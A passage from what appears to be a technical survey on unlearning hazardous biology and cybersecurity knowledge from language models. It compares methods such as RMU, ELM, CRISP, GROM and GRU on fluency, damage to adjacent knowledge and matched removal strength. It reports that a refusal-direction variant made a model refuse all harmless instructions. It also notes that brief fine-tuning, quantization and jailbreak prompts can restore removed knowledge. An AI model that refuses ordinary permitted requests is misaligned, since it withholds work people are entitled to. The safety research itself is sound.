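None of the twelve methods is a weight editor, so TRIAGE can't show whether editing damages adjacent knowledge less than fine-tuning does. Testing this would require an editor that works from ordinary documents, such as GROM, the closed-form edit by Batorski and colleagues. Evaluators would have to run it on one of TRIAGE's models with the same forget texts and report accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security separately. Because one edit takes seconds, they could test many edit strengths and show how adjacent accuracy falls as removal increases.

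GROM takes its retained keys from WikiText, which is also TRIAGE's generic text. A small shift on WikiText would show only that the edit preserved the kind of text it was designed to preserve, so the evaluators should use another source of generic text. They could also compute a second edit that includes harmless biology and security texts among the retained keys. Comparing the two edits would show how much better the constraint protects adjacent knowledge when it covers that knowledge directly, as long as the test uses different texts from the edit.

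The internal measure should cover the same matrices for every method, because measuring only the matrices each method edits would not give comparable numbers. GROM changes a single down-projection on WMDP, but the adapters change the attention and MLP matrices of all layers, so TRIAGE includes them all. When Ataee and Triantafillou restricted the measure to attention matrices, the shifts for RMU and NPO were 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as with MLP matrices alone.

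Finally, the test would need more questions, because even the full computer security test is too small to separate methods as close as NPO and SimNPO. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes one way to get more. A language model writes open-ended questions from keywords in the forget texts, and evaluators compare the answers before and after unlearning. The paper warns that multiple-choice tests may overstate how much knowledge survives, because a model can still pick the right letter even when it can no longer write a coherent answer.

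## Fluency and missing answers in generated text

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that appears when a model writes. After RMU removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's MMLU score was still 61.15%, but the fluency of its writing on security topics fell by almost half. MT-Bench doesn't cover the removed topics, so researchers have looked for this damage by having models write about the removed field and answer harmless questions closely related to it.

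### ELM: writing like a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, made fluency on the removed topic an explicit goal. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), trains a model to continue hazardous text as a novice would. The training target comes from the original model, which reads each forget text on its own, then after a sentence attributing it to an expert, and then after one attributing it to a novice. If these readings give the next token the probabilities *p*, *p*_expert and *p*_novice, its target probability is proportional to

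*p* × (*p*_novice / *p*_expert)^η

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. If the term has a probability of 0.8 after the expert sentence and 0.5 after the novice sentence, its target probability is 0.27 with η = 1 and 0.02 with η = 3.

Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500 for Zephyr-7B. At that strength, the target depends almost entirely on the ratio and very little on which word fits the sentence. This may be why smaller models trained without further help wrote gibberish about the removed topic.

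ELM therefore adds a fluency term for these models. It uses the target distribution to generate a continuation of a hazardous prompt, then trains the model to produce that continuation. Before generating, it adds a sentence that calls the topic harmful and proposes a more enjoyable one, so the model learns to change the subject. A retain term keeps predictions on other text close to the original model's. On Zephyr, ELM trains only small LoRA adapters in layers 4 to 7.

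To measure fluency, Gandikota and colleagues had each model write up to 500 tokens in reply to WMDP questions. They then used a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, to score the perplexity of the replies. A lower score on this measure, called reverse perplexity, means more predictable text.

| Model and method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
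| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM without the fluency term | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |

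On Zephyr, the two methods removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge and kept similar MMLU scores, but ELM's text was much more predictable. This advantage comes from the fluency term, since reverse perplexity rose to 29.8 without it. The term was hardly necessary for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

RMU had the lower reverse perplexity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it left much more biology knowledge in place. Gandikota and colleagues set RMU's coefficient to 6.5 in all their runs, which may be too small for Llama.

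Repetitive text also scores well on reverse perplexity. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced ELM's targets with random ones, reverse perplexity was 9.5, better than the full method's 11.0 in the same test. Yet the sample reply only repeated the word "crefactor" with a rising number.

Predictable text can also be irrelevant or false. When asked about a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus, the ELM model generated text that suggested a more fun subject and then stated that the virus had mutated into a form of computer virus. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherent meaning and that the method somewhat damages closely related knowledge.

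### CRISP: suppressing selected features

RMU and ELM both change a model's activations on forget texts as a whole. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, argue that this also disturbs related harmless concepts, and they suppress only selected parts of the activation instead. To find these parts, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a much longer list of numbers *a*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

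*a* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec

The function σ sets many entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in *a*, so that only a few are active for each token. Each entry is called a feature, and many correspond to a recognisable topic, such as viral infections.

CRISP compares the features' activity on the forget texts and on harmless texts from the same field. It first selects the features that are active on many more tokens of the forget texts (10 to 50 features in the final runs), then keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as large on the forget texts. LoRA fine-tuning pushes these features toward zero on hazardous text, while a retain loss keeps activations on the harmless texts near their original values. A small extra term does the same for 20 textbook-style passages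 on subjects such as vaccines or malware.

CRISP needs a good autoencoder for the model, and a single feature can respond to unrelated subjects. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, CRISP selected a feature that an automatic description linked to flowers. The feature was also active on text about viral replication, so suppressing it might affect both subjects.

### Judged fluency on two models

Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best by multiple-choice scores on held-out questions, without considering fluency. Each chosen model then continued 100 short prompts per field, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking", for up to 50 tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the fluency of each continuation as 0, 1 or 2.

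In the table, adjacent accuracy covers high-school and college biology for the biology target, and high-school and college computer science for the cybersecurity target. The fluency column gives the mean and standard deviation across prompts.

| Target, model and method | Hazardous (%) | Adjacent (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 ± 0.64 |
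| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 ± 0.30 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 ± 0.51 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 ± 0.61 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 ± 0.68 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 ± 0.57 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 ± 0.42 |
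| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B, original | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 ± 0.56 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 30.8 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 0.99 ± 0.61 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 ± 0.58 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 ± 0.58 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B, original | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 ± 0.47 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 28.9 | 29.0 | 38.7 | 0.76 ± 0.63 |
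| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 ± 0.61 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 ± 0.56 |

RMU lost between 29% and 55% of the original fluency score, and CRISP lost between 10% and 38%. CRISP scored higher than RMU in all four comparisons, but three of the gaps are only 0.16 to 0.21 points. With 100 prompts and spreads this wide, the margin of error for a gap is about 0.16 points. Only the gap of 0.46 for cybersecurity on Llama is clear on its own. (ELM's two biology spreads are too small for whole-number scores with those averages, so they are unreliable.)

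CRISP lowered accuracy on the adjacent biology test by three points or less, while RMU lowered it by nine points on Llama and six or seven on Gemma. The adjacent computer science test has roughly 100 questions, too few to distinguish RMU's scores from CRISP's. Neither test includes virology or computer security, the subjects that RMU had damaged most in earlier experiments.

ELM's biology text scored well below RMU's, the reverse of Gandikota and colleagues' result on Zephyr. Part of the reason may be that the judge was instructed to treat repetition as a fault, whereas repetition improves the reverse-perplexity score. In one example, ELM followed "Viral replication requires host cells" with "blah blah blah" and then repeated that it was not going to talk about that. Another possible reason is that Ashuach and colleagues tuned ELM's strength and learning rate but not the weight of its fluency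 term.

CRISP may have had an advantage in this test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both CRISP's 20 training passages and the test prompts, which cover similar harmless topics, and it also judged the results. RMU had no comparable training.

The fluency rating doesn't measure relevance, so the judge also rated how clearly each continuation dealt with the intended concept. RMU and CRISP both averaged 1.58 out of 2 when applied to Llama and tested on the biology prompts. This second rating doesn't measure grammar or logic, so a jumble of words about viruses can still score well, and neither rating measures whether the text is true.

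### Questions written from the forget texts

A model can write fluently about a field and still fail to answer harmless questions about it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* calls such a failure a knowledge hole if the question is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget texts don't contain the answer.

To find missing knowledge close to the target in WMDP biology, the researchers had a language model read 200 of the forget papers and write five questions about general, safe knowledge for each, based on terms in the paper. The examples in its prompt included a question about what cytomegalovirus is. An automatic filter then removed invalid questions and any that a forget text could help answer. Only 105 of the 1,000 questions remained, probably because the papers contain so much ordinary biology.

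GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means the answer is incomplete or gibberish. The original Zephyr averaged 7.8, and none of its answers scored 1. The published RMU version averaged 4.5, and 45.7% of its answers scored 1. Standard benchmarks showed little of this damage. Scores on MMLU and MT-Bench again fell only slightly, and scores on an easy science test and TruthfulQA barely changed.

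### A trained search for more failures

The second stage tests for failures further from the target. Another language model, Llama-2-7B, rewrites seed questions and is trained by reinforcement learning to produce ones that the unlearned model answers badly. Invalid questions earn no reward, while valid questions that get a gibberish answer earn the most, 10 points. Smaller rewards for novelty in wording and meaning discourage repetition.

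The procedure saves every question that earned the full 10 points during training, which for RMU was 1,627 questions. Filtering for validity and overlap with the forget texts reduced these to 359, and removing similar questions left 75. The original Zephyr averaged 7.7 on these 75, and 98.7% of the RMU model's answers scored 1.

The researchers also tested three methods based on output probabilities. They applied these to Mistral-7B-Instruct and used a different forget set, so only the RMU row concerns WMDP. That forget set contained 50 harmful samples on topics such as drug abuse and weapons.

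| Method | Adjacent questions, answers scoring 1 (%) | Searched questions, answers scoring 1 (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

The search kept only questions that the model had already failed, so the figures for searched questions do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A long enough search could report a figure near 100% even if the model failed on just one harmless question in ten thousand. The 98.7% figure shows that many different failures exist and that a second rating confirmed nearly all of them.

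The 45.7% figure is more informative because the researchers did not select the adjacent questions by how the unlearned model answered them. But these questions come from terms in the forget papers, so they are closer to the targeted knowledge than most of what a biology student would ask. With 105 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

The searched questions suggest which topics each method damages. For RMU, they were mostly about virology, vaccines and diagnostics, and included one about the limits of global influenza surveillance. This fits RMU's concentrated losses on MMLU subjects. For the other methods, the questions covered a range of everyday topics, such as washing hands and catching butterflies.

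On the searched questions, LLMU's answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for fluency but 1.1 for relevance, while RMU's averaged about 1.1 on both. Measuring fluency alone would therefore have underestimated the damage from LLMU.

The result doesn't depend on one judge or on LoRA training. When the researchers repeated LLMU with full fine-tuning and three random seeds, three judge models gave 21% to 24% of the adjacent answers the lowest score. This share is lower than the 38.5% with LoRA but far higher than the original model's, which was below 1%.

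### Damage near complete removal, and attempts to repair it

In the LLMU run, much of the damage came late in training. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the hazardous requests, and only 0.6% of its answers to adjacent questions scored 1. By step 740, the harmful answers had disappeared, but 38.5% of the adjacent answers scored 1. Stopping slightly earlier would have avoided most of this damage but left a small amount of harmful behaviour.

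Repairing the damage afterwards was difficult. Fine-tuning the LLMU model on the failed questions restored its adjacent answers, but harmful answers also returned, on 10% of requests with ordinary training and 90% with a KL loss. The researchers then tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. The share of adjacent answers scoring 1 was 38.5% at first, then 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% over three rounds. Each new search still found questions on which at least 87% of the answers scored 1.

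In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. They tested it on harmless tasks that shared only general patterns, such as step-by-step instructions, with the removed answers. After unlearning with RMU, the model lost more than 79% of its original response quality on these tasks, although its scores on general benchmarks fell only modestly. A model can therefore fail on a harmless request because it resembles the removed answers in form, even when the topic is different.

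SPAR, a method from You and colleagues, removes the main directions of the activations before computing the forget loss, an idea similar to CIR's. It also trains the model on forget texts with the content words masked, to preserve ordinary sentence structure. SPAR kept over 98% of the original response quality, and none of the test attacks succeeded. They did not test it on WMDP, so it is unclear whether SPAR would work as well on virology, where the harmless questions share both vocabulary and form with the forget texts.

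### The missing tests of weight editors

No published study appears to have used fluency ratings or knowledge-hole questions to test a weight editor on hazardous knowledge. The experiments above all use fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report only WMDP and MMLU accuracy for the closed-form method UUE, and AlphaEdit's fluency scores come from edits to short facts.

GROM might harm writing much as RMU does, because the two methods have similar targets. A developer could test this by running GROM on Zephyr with the same 105 adjacent questions and comparing the result directly with RMU's 45.7%.

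### Whether incoherent text is a defect

If a model responds to a hazardous prompt with nonsense, an attacker at least gets nothing useful. *BLADE* (2026), whose method sometimes produces such output, argues that it can be better than a plausible wrong answer, which could mislead the user. A developer could replace the nonsense with "I don't know". *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) takes this approach. It treats incoherent strings as the intended result and replaces them with a fixed refusal.

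*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) sets a stricter standard that requires a model to consistently refuse questions about forgotten knowledge. A model fails if it invents an answer, or if it refuses at first but answers when the user rephrases the question. ELM's claim about the Epstein-Barr virus would fail this test even though the text is readable.

Building refusal into the weights can also make a model refuse harmless instructions. *Beyond Forgetting* replaced the random direction in an RMU-like method with one associated with refusal. Llama-3-8B then refused 100% of a set of harmless instructions, compared with 3.8% before unlearning and 4.8% with a random direction. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. Zephyr's refusals rose less with the refusal direction, from 8.6% to 37.5%.

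Replacing nonsense after the model has generated it avoids this problem, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip that step. Replacement also doesn't restore lost knowledge. A student who asks how cholera bacteria survive in the environment gets no answer whether the model produces nonsense or a refusal, so incoherent text is a defect on harmless questions even if it is acceptable on hazardous ones.

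Evaluators should therefore report gibberish separately from coherent responses that lack the correct answer. The judge instructions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) would suit this purpose, because they count a correct answer surrounded by nonsense as gibberish, but not a clear refusal or a coherent wrong answer. Evaluators would still need to check accuracy separately on the harmless questions to catch fluent mistakes.

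## Comparing methods at equal removal strength

Almost any unlearning method does little damage at a mild setting and a lot at a strong one. Published comparisons usually give one row per method, so a low damage figure can come from a good method or from a mild setting. Removal strength, which earlier chapters gave as a percentage, helps to separate the two:

removal strength = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

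On this scale, a 30-point drop in biology accuracy is a removal strength of 0.78 for Zephyr-7B but only 0.49 for gpt-oss-120b, which starts with much higher accuracy.

### One method at eight settings

Batorski and colleagues varied only the edit strength of GROM, their closed-form edit, on TOFU-10%. The forgetting score below averages the wording score, the extraction score and 1 minus the probability of the true answer.

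| Edit strength | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.601 | 0.595 |
| 25 | 0.817 | 0.598 |
| 45 | 0.866 | 0.600 |
| 65 | 0.906 | 0.585 |
| 90 | 0.937 | 0.534 |
| 130 | 0.957 | 0.401 |
| 200 | 0.975 | 0.127 |

As GROM's strength increased to 45, forgetting rose more than fourfold with no measurable change in utility. At 200, the model was nearly useless. Results from either strength alone would therefore give a misleading picture of GROM's side effects.

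A model never trained on the forget set scores about 0.81 on the same forgetting measure. GROM reached that level at a strength of 25, so in this test the damage began only after the edit had removed more than necessary. WMDP has no such reference model, which makes it harder to tell when a method has removed too much.

Dividing the damage by the amount removed does not correct for the setting, because the damage per unit removed changes so much with the setting. Raising the setting from 45 to 65 increased forgetting by 0.040 and reduced utility by 0.015. Raising it from 130 to 200 increased forgetting by only 0.018 and reduced utility by 0.274.

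Lowering GROM's retain weight seems to move the model along roughly the same trade-off curve between forgetting and utility as raising its edit strength. At a strength of 65, halving the retain weight from 100 to 50 gave a forgetting score of 0.943 and a utility of 0.508, close to the results for a strength of 90.

### Outright wins in the GROM comparison

Some methods can be compared even from a table with one row per method. If one method removes at least as much as another and does less damage, it is the better method. Weakening it to match the other's removal strength should only reduce its damage further, so a difference in strength can't explain its advantage. This assumes that damage falls as a method gets weaker, which holds in GROM's sweep apart from differences small enough to be noise.

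The next table applies the test to the WMDP biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the published accuracies.

| Method | Removal strength | MMLU loss (points) | GROM compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROM | 0.92 | 10 | – |
| NPO | 0.96 | 14 | undecided |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 21 | undecided |
| Gradient difference | 0.96 | 39 | undecided |
| "I don't know", preference loss | 0.83 | 21 | GROM wins |
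| "I don't know", ordinary loss | 0.81 | 18 | GROM wins |
| UnDIAL | 0.79 | 20 | GROM wins |

GROM removed more hazardous knowledge than UnDIAL and both "I don't know" methods, and the model lost about half as much general knowledge as it did with those methods. Weaker removal therefore doesn't explain GROM's smaller side effects, though better settings might still improve the other methods.

However, NPO, itself a fine-tuning method, also beats the same three fine-tuning methods outright. GROM's clear wins over them therefore provide little evidence about whether editing is better than fine-tuning.

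The comparison with NPO itself is inconclusive, because GROM removed slightly less and did slightly less damage. The difference in removal is within sampling error, so the two methods may have removed the same amount, in which case GROM would be the better method. But if GROM did remove less, matching NPO's removal could do much more damage, because on TOFU the last few hundredths of forgetting reduced utility the most.

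Gradient difference lost 29 more points on MMLU than GROM, but this does not clearly show that GROM is better. Gradient difference may have trained just past the point of collapse, and a slightly shorter run might have preserved far more MMLU accuracy. SimNPO collapsed in this way on Zephyr during its second pass through the cybersecurity data. NPO clearly beat gradient difference, keeping MMLU 25 points higher at the same biology accuracy.

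### The same test on RMU's original results

The scores that Li and colleagues published for Zephyr in 2024 give a clearer result. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Method | Strength, biology | Strength, cybersecurity | MMLU loss | Virology loss | Computer security loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 26.5 | 20 |
| SCRUB | 0.51 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 3 |
| SSD | 0.35 | 0.47 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 13 |
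| LLMU | 0.11 | 0.24 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 12 |

RMU removed more of the hazardous knowledge in both fields than the three older methods did, and it lost the least accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. It also did better than them on college biology.

On virology and computer security, RMU removed the most hazardous knowledge but also lost the most adjacent knowledge. A weaker version of RMU, matched to SCRUB's removal strength, might have lost more or less adjacent knowledge than SCRUB did. The original experiment therefore shows that RMU protects general knowledge better than the older methods, but not that it protects introductory virology better.

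### Trade-off curves and retention budgets

The most complete way to compare methods is to run each one at many settings and plot damage against removal strength. Each method's curve shows the least damage it achieved at each strength, so a reader can compare the methods at any strength. If two curves cross, neither method is better overall.

Such curves take little compute for GROM on WMDP, where the weight change is proportional to the edit strength, so scaling one solution gives all the others. For a fine-tuning method that takes more than 20 minutes per run, 50 settings would take about 17 hours on one processor. That is practical for an eight-billion-parameter model but much less so for a very large one.

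Comparing methods at a fixed retention budget takes less work. Evaluators agree in advance how much general knowledge a method may destroy, tune each method to remove as much hazardous knowledge as possible within that limit, and compare only how much each one removes. They can also hold removal equal and compare the damage, as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained the GRIP models to match the baselines' cybersecurity scores.

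The budget has to cover the subjects that removal is likely to damage. If it only required a model to keep 95% of its MMLU score, the original RMU version of Zephyr would pass with 98%, even though its virology score had fallen nearly to chance. GROM kept only about 85% of Llama-3's MMLU score, so it would have to be applied less strongly to pass. How much hazardous biology knowledge would then return is unknown, because the WMDP results cover only one edit strength.

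### Unlearning with Control

Tuning every method to the same budget is slow, and some methods respond abruptly to their settings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a way to adjust the damage after unlearning. Their procedure, Unlearning with Control, mixes the old and new weights:

*W*_mixed = (1 − α)*W*_old + α*W*_new

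Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. The procedure finds the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a chosen share of the original model's score on retained questions, then compares the resulting mixed models' scores on the forget set. Because both scores change fairly smoothly with α, a binary search finds the value quickly, without retraining.

In the first chapter's toy example, the same method looks almost useless or almost perfect after calibration, depending on when training stopped. After 11 steps of fine-tuning, the retained output had fallen from 2 to 1.1 and the forget output from 3.6 to 1.4. Mixing can bring the retained output back to 1.8, or 90% of its original value, but this requires an α of about 0.22, which raises the forget output to 3.1. After 100 steps, the retained output was 1.97, so the model needs no mixing and the forget output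 stays at 0.03.

Wang, Han and colleagues tested six methods on TOFU, deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. They required the small model Phi-1.5 to keep 95% of its score on the retained data and Llama-2-7B to keep 90%. The table gives extraction strength on the forget set after mixing. Lower values mean more forgetting.

| Method | Phi, 1% | Phi, 5% | Phi, 10% | Llama, 1% | Llama, 5% | Llama, 10% |
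|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
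| RMU | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

No method ranked first in every test. Gradient ascent ranked first in two of the Phi tests, but on the 5% test it removed almost nothing when the questions and answers were reworded (0.235, compared with 0.237 before unlearning). Gradient difference and gradient ascent with a KL term did better than their reputation, and Wang, Han and colleagues conclude that such methods remain competitive if a developer tunes the retain term.

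RMU did poorly here, although it beats older methods on WMDP. Before mixing, the RMU models scored zero on both the forget set and the retained questions, so the calibration started from badly damaged models. The poor result may reflect those training runs, or RMU's unsuitability for short facts, more than its performance on hazardous biology.

### How stable the calibrated rankings are

Mixing brought the methods to only approximately the same retention. In the 5% test on Llama, the target was an extraction strength of 0.745 on retained questions, but the actual values ranged from 0.711 to 0.778. The two methods that forgot the most, NPO and gradient ascent with KL, both scored 0.721, below the target.

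The ranking also depends on tuning. Wang, Han and colleagues used one retain weight per method for all tests. In the 5% test on Llama, raising gradient difference's retain weight from 2 to 4 would have lowered the method's score from 0.34 to 0.09. Raising NPO's weight from 20 to 50 would have lowered its score from 0.11 to 0.04 and put it first.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the retention target. Wang, Han and colleagues write that the order stays the same at different targets, but it changes in their own results for Llama. With a target of 40% or 60% of the original retained score, gradient ascent caused more forgetting than RMU (0.12 against 0.21, and 0.16 against 0.33, where lower scores mean more forgetting). With a target of 90%, it caused much less (0.70 against 0.40). The trade-off curves of the two methods cross, so a ranking at one target does not necessarily hold at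 another.

NPO's figures in that test are also odd. Its score on the forget set was 0.19 at the 40% target, 0.28 at 60% and 0.12 at 90%. Mixing in more of the original model should restore knowledge, so the three figures probably don't come from mixing a single NPO run.

### GRU at three retention levels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, used weight mixing to test a new form of constrained fine-tuning. Like some of the methods in the chapter on GRIP, Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU) projects the forget gradient *g*_f away from the retain gradient *g*_r, but it does so only when their inner product is negative:

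*g* = *g*_f − (⟨*g*_f, *g*_r⟩ / ‖*g*_r‖²) *g*_r

For example, if *g*_r is (1, 0) and *g*_f is (−3, 4), the step becomes (0, 4). GRU estimates *g*_r with a running average over recent batches because a single batch gives a noisy direction.

The table shows the results for Phi-1.5 on TOFU-5% after mixing. Forget quality is a statistical measure, on a log scale, of how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model that never saw the forget set. Zero is a perfect match, and the original model scores −28.8.

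| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent + GRU | NPO | NPO + GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU improved both methods at every level, and did so on TOFU-10% too. Since utility is equal within each row, weaker removal can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence than most unlearning papers offer for a new method.

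The order also reverses with GRU, where gradient ascent produced slightly more forgetting than NPO at 85% retention but less at 90% and 95%. Both methods produced much less forgetting at high retention. Before mixing, NPO with GRU had a forget quality of −0.9, close to a perfect match, but it kept only 76% of the original utility.

Wang, Wang and colleagues did not calibrate their WMDP results, but some of them are still outright wins for GRU. On Zephyr, adding GRU to NPO lowered biology accuracy from 26.6% to 25.6%, left cybersecurity at 27.9% and raised MMLU from 30.3% to 37.0%. Adding it to RMU left biology at 26%, lowered cybersecurity from 31% to 28% and raised MMLU from 41% to 44%. Both baselines were poor, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues had reduced RMU's retain weight from 1,200 to 100 to make training stable, and their RMU baseline did far more damage than Li and colleagues' version.

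### Whether mixing is fair to editors

Both mixing studies test only methods that rely on gradient training, so neither shows how weight-editing methods would rank. Mixing would also affect weight editing and fine-tuning differently.

For GROM on WMDP, mixing is the same as choosing a lower edit strength. If the edit has a strength of 45, a mixture with α = 0.5 is exactly the edit with a strength of 22.5. A developer could therefore get the calibrated model directly by choosing that strength. On TOFU, mixing is only approximately the same as lowering the strength, because GROM edits several layers in turn and recomputes the keys after each one.

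For a fine-tuned model, the mixture lies on a straight line between the old and new weights, and training may never have passed near it. A gentler training run could give a better model at the same retention. GRU's results are weak evidence for this. On Llama-2-7B, stricter limits on the size of each gradient step raised the utility of gradient ascent with GRU from 82% to 90% of the original, and forget quality fell only from −3.5 to −4.8. On Phi-1.5, mixing raised utility from 69% to 90%, but forget quality fell from −5.1 to −15.2. The models and starting points differ, so this isn't a direct test, but comparisons that use mixing may well underestimate how well fine-tuning performs when its settings are tuned. Wang, Han and colleagues reply that tuning takes a lot of computation and often fails to reach the desired retention.

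The effect of mixing also varies between editors. AlphaEdit's null-space constraint still holds after mixing, because a change that has no effect on a retained key still has none when it is halved. Mixing breaks ZeroUnlearn's guarantee, however, because any mixture restores part of the outputs that the edit removed.

Mixing can also only weaken removal, so it can't correct a method that has removed too little. Methods that changed almost nothing in the TRIAGE tests would keep α = 1 and still show no removal.

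### The bottom of the WMDP scale

All these comparisons assume that a model without hazardous knowledge would score 25% on WMDP. That score would probably be higher, because some questions test harmless knowledge. For example, some cybersecurity questions cover basic concepts of reconnaissance (the information-gathering stage of an attack) and the uses of well-known security tools. One check of 128 cybersecurity questions found 20 harmless. A model that answered 60% of those 20 correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 30% on the 128 questions.

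If the floor were 30%, RMU's cybersecurity score of 28.2% on Zephyr would mean that it had removed all the hazardous knowledge and some harmless knowledge. Many methods in earlier chapters also scored between 25% and 30% on cybersecurity, so ranking them by how close they came to 25% could favor those that removed more harmless knowledge.

A model can sometimes use shortcuts to find the right option without knowing the subject, such as picking the longest or most detailed one. A precise method should leave this skill intact, so the model would still score above chance. A method that badly damages the model removes this skill too, so its measured removal strength is higher.

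In the GRU tests, gradient ascent and gradient difference both left Zephyr with a biology accuracy of 24.74%, the score expected if both models always chose the same letter. Their removal strength was slightly above 1, but their MMLU scores were also near chance.

GROM left biology accuracy at 29%, and its three closest rivals left it slightly lower. Whether GROM beats them depends on the real floor for biology accuracy. If that floor were 29% or higher, all four methods would have removed everything the test can measure, and GROM would win because it lost the least on MMLU. GROM would beat UnDIAL and the "I don't know" methods either way.

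### Equal scores and unequal depth

Two models with the same WMDP score may differ in how easily the hazardous knowledge can be recovered. Li and colleagues argue that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that is true only if the knowledge has been removed, not just blocked. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests of RMU, a short round of fine-tuning restored nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge, so RMU had mostly blocked it.

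Wang, Han and colleagues looked for a measure that such attacks affect less. They trained 24 unlearned models on TOFU and scored them with five measures, before and after four kinds of interference: jailbreak prompts, decoding the model's internal activations, brief retraining, and random changes to the reference answers. A good measure should rank the models in about the same order each time. Extraction strength did best overall, and ROUGE-L was among the least reliable. They did not test multiple-choice accuracy because it depends on hand-written questions.

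Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can also bring back removed knowledge. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group, so if unlearning moved it only slightly, rounding may give it the same value it would have had without unlearning. Batorski and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The table gives each model's score at full precision and at four bits.

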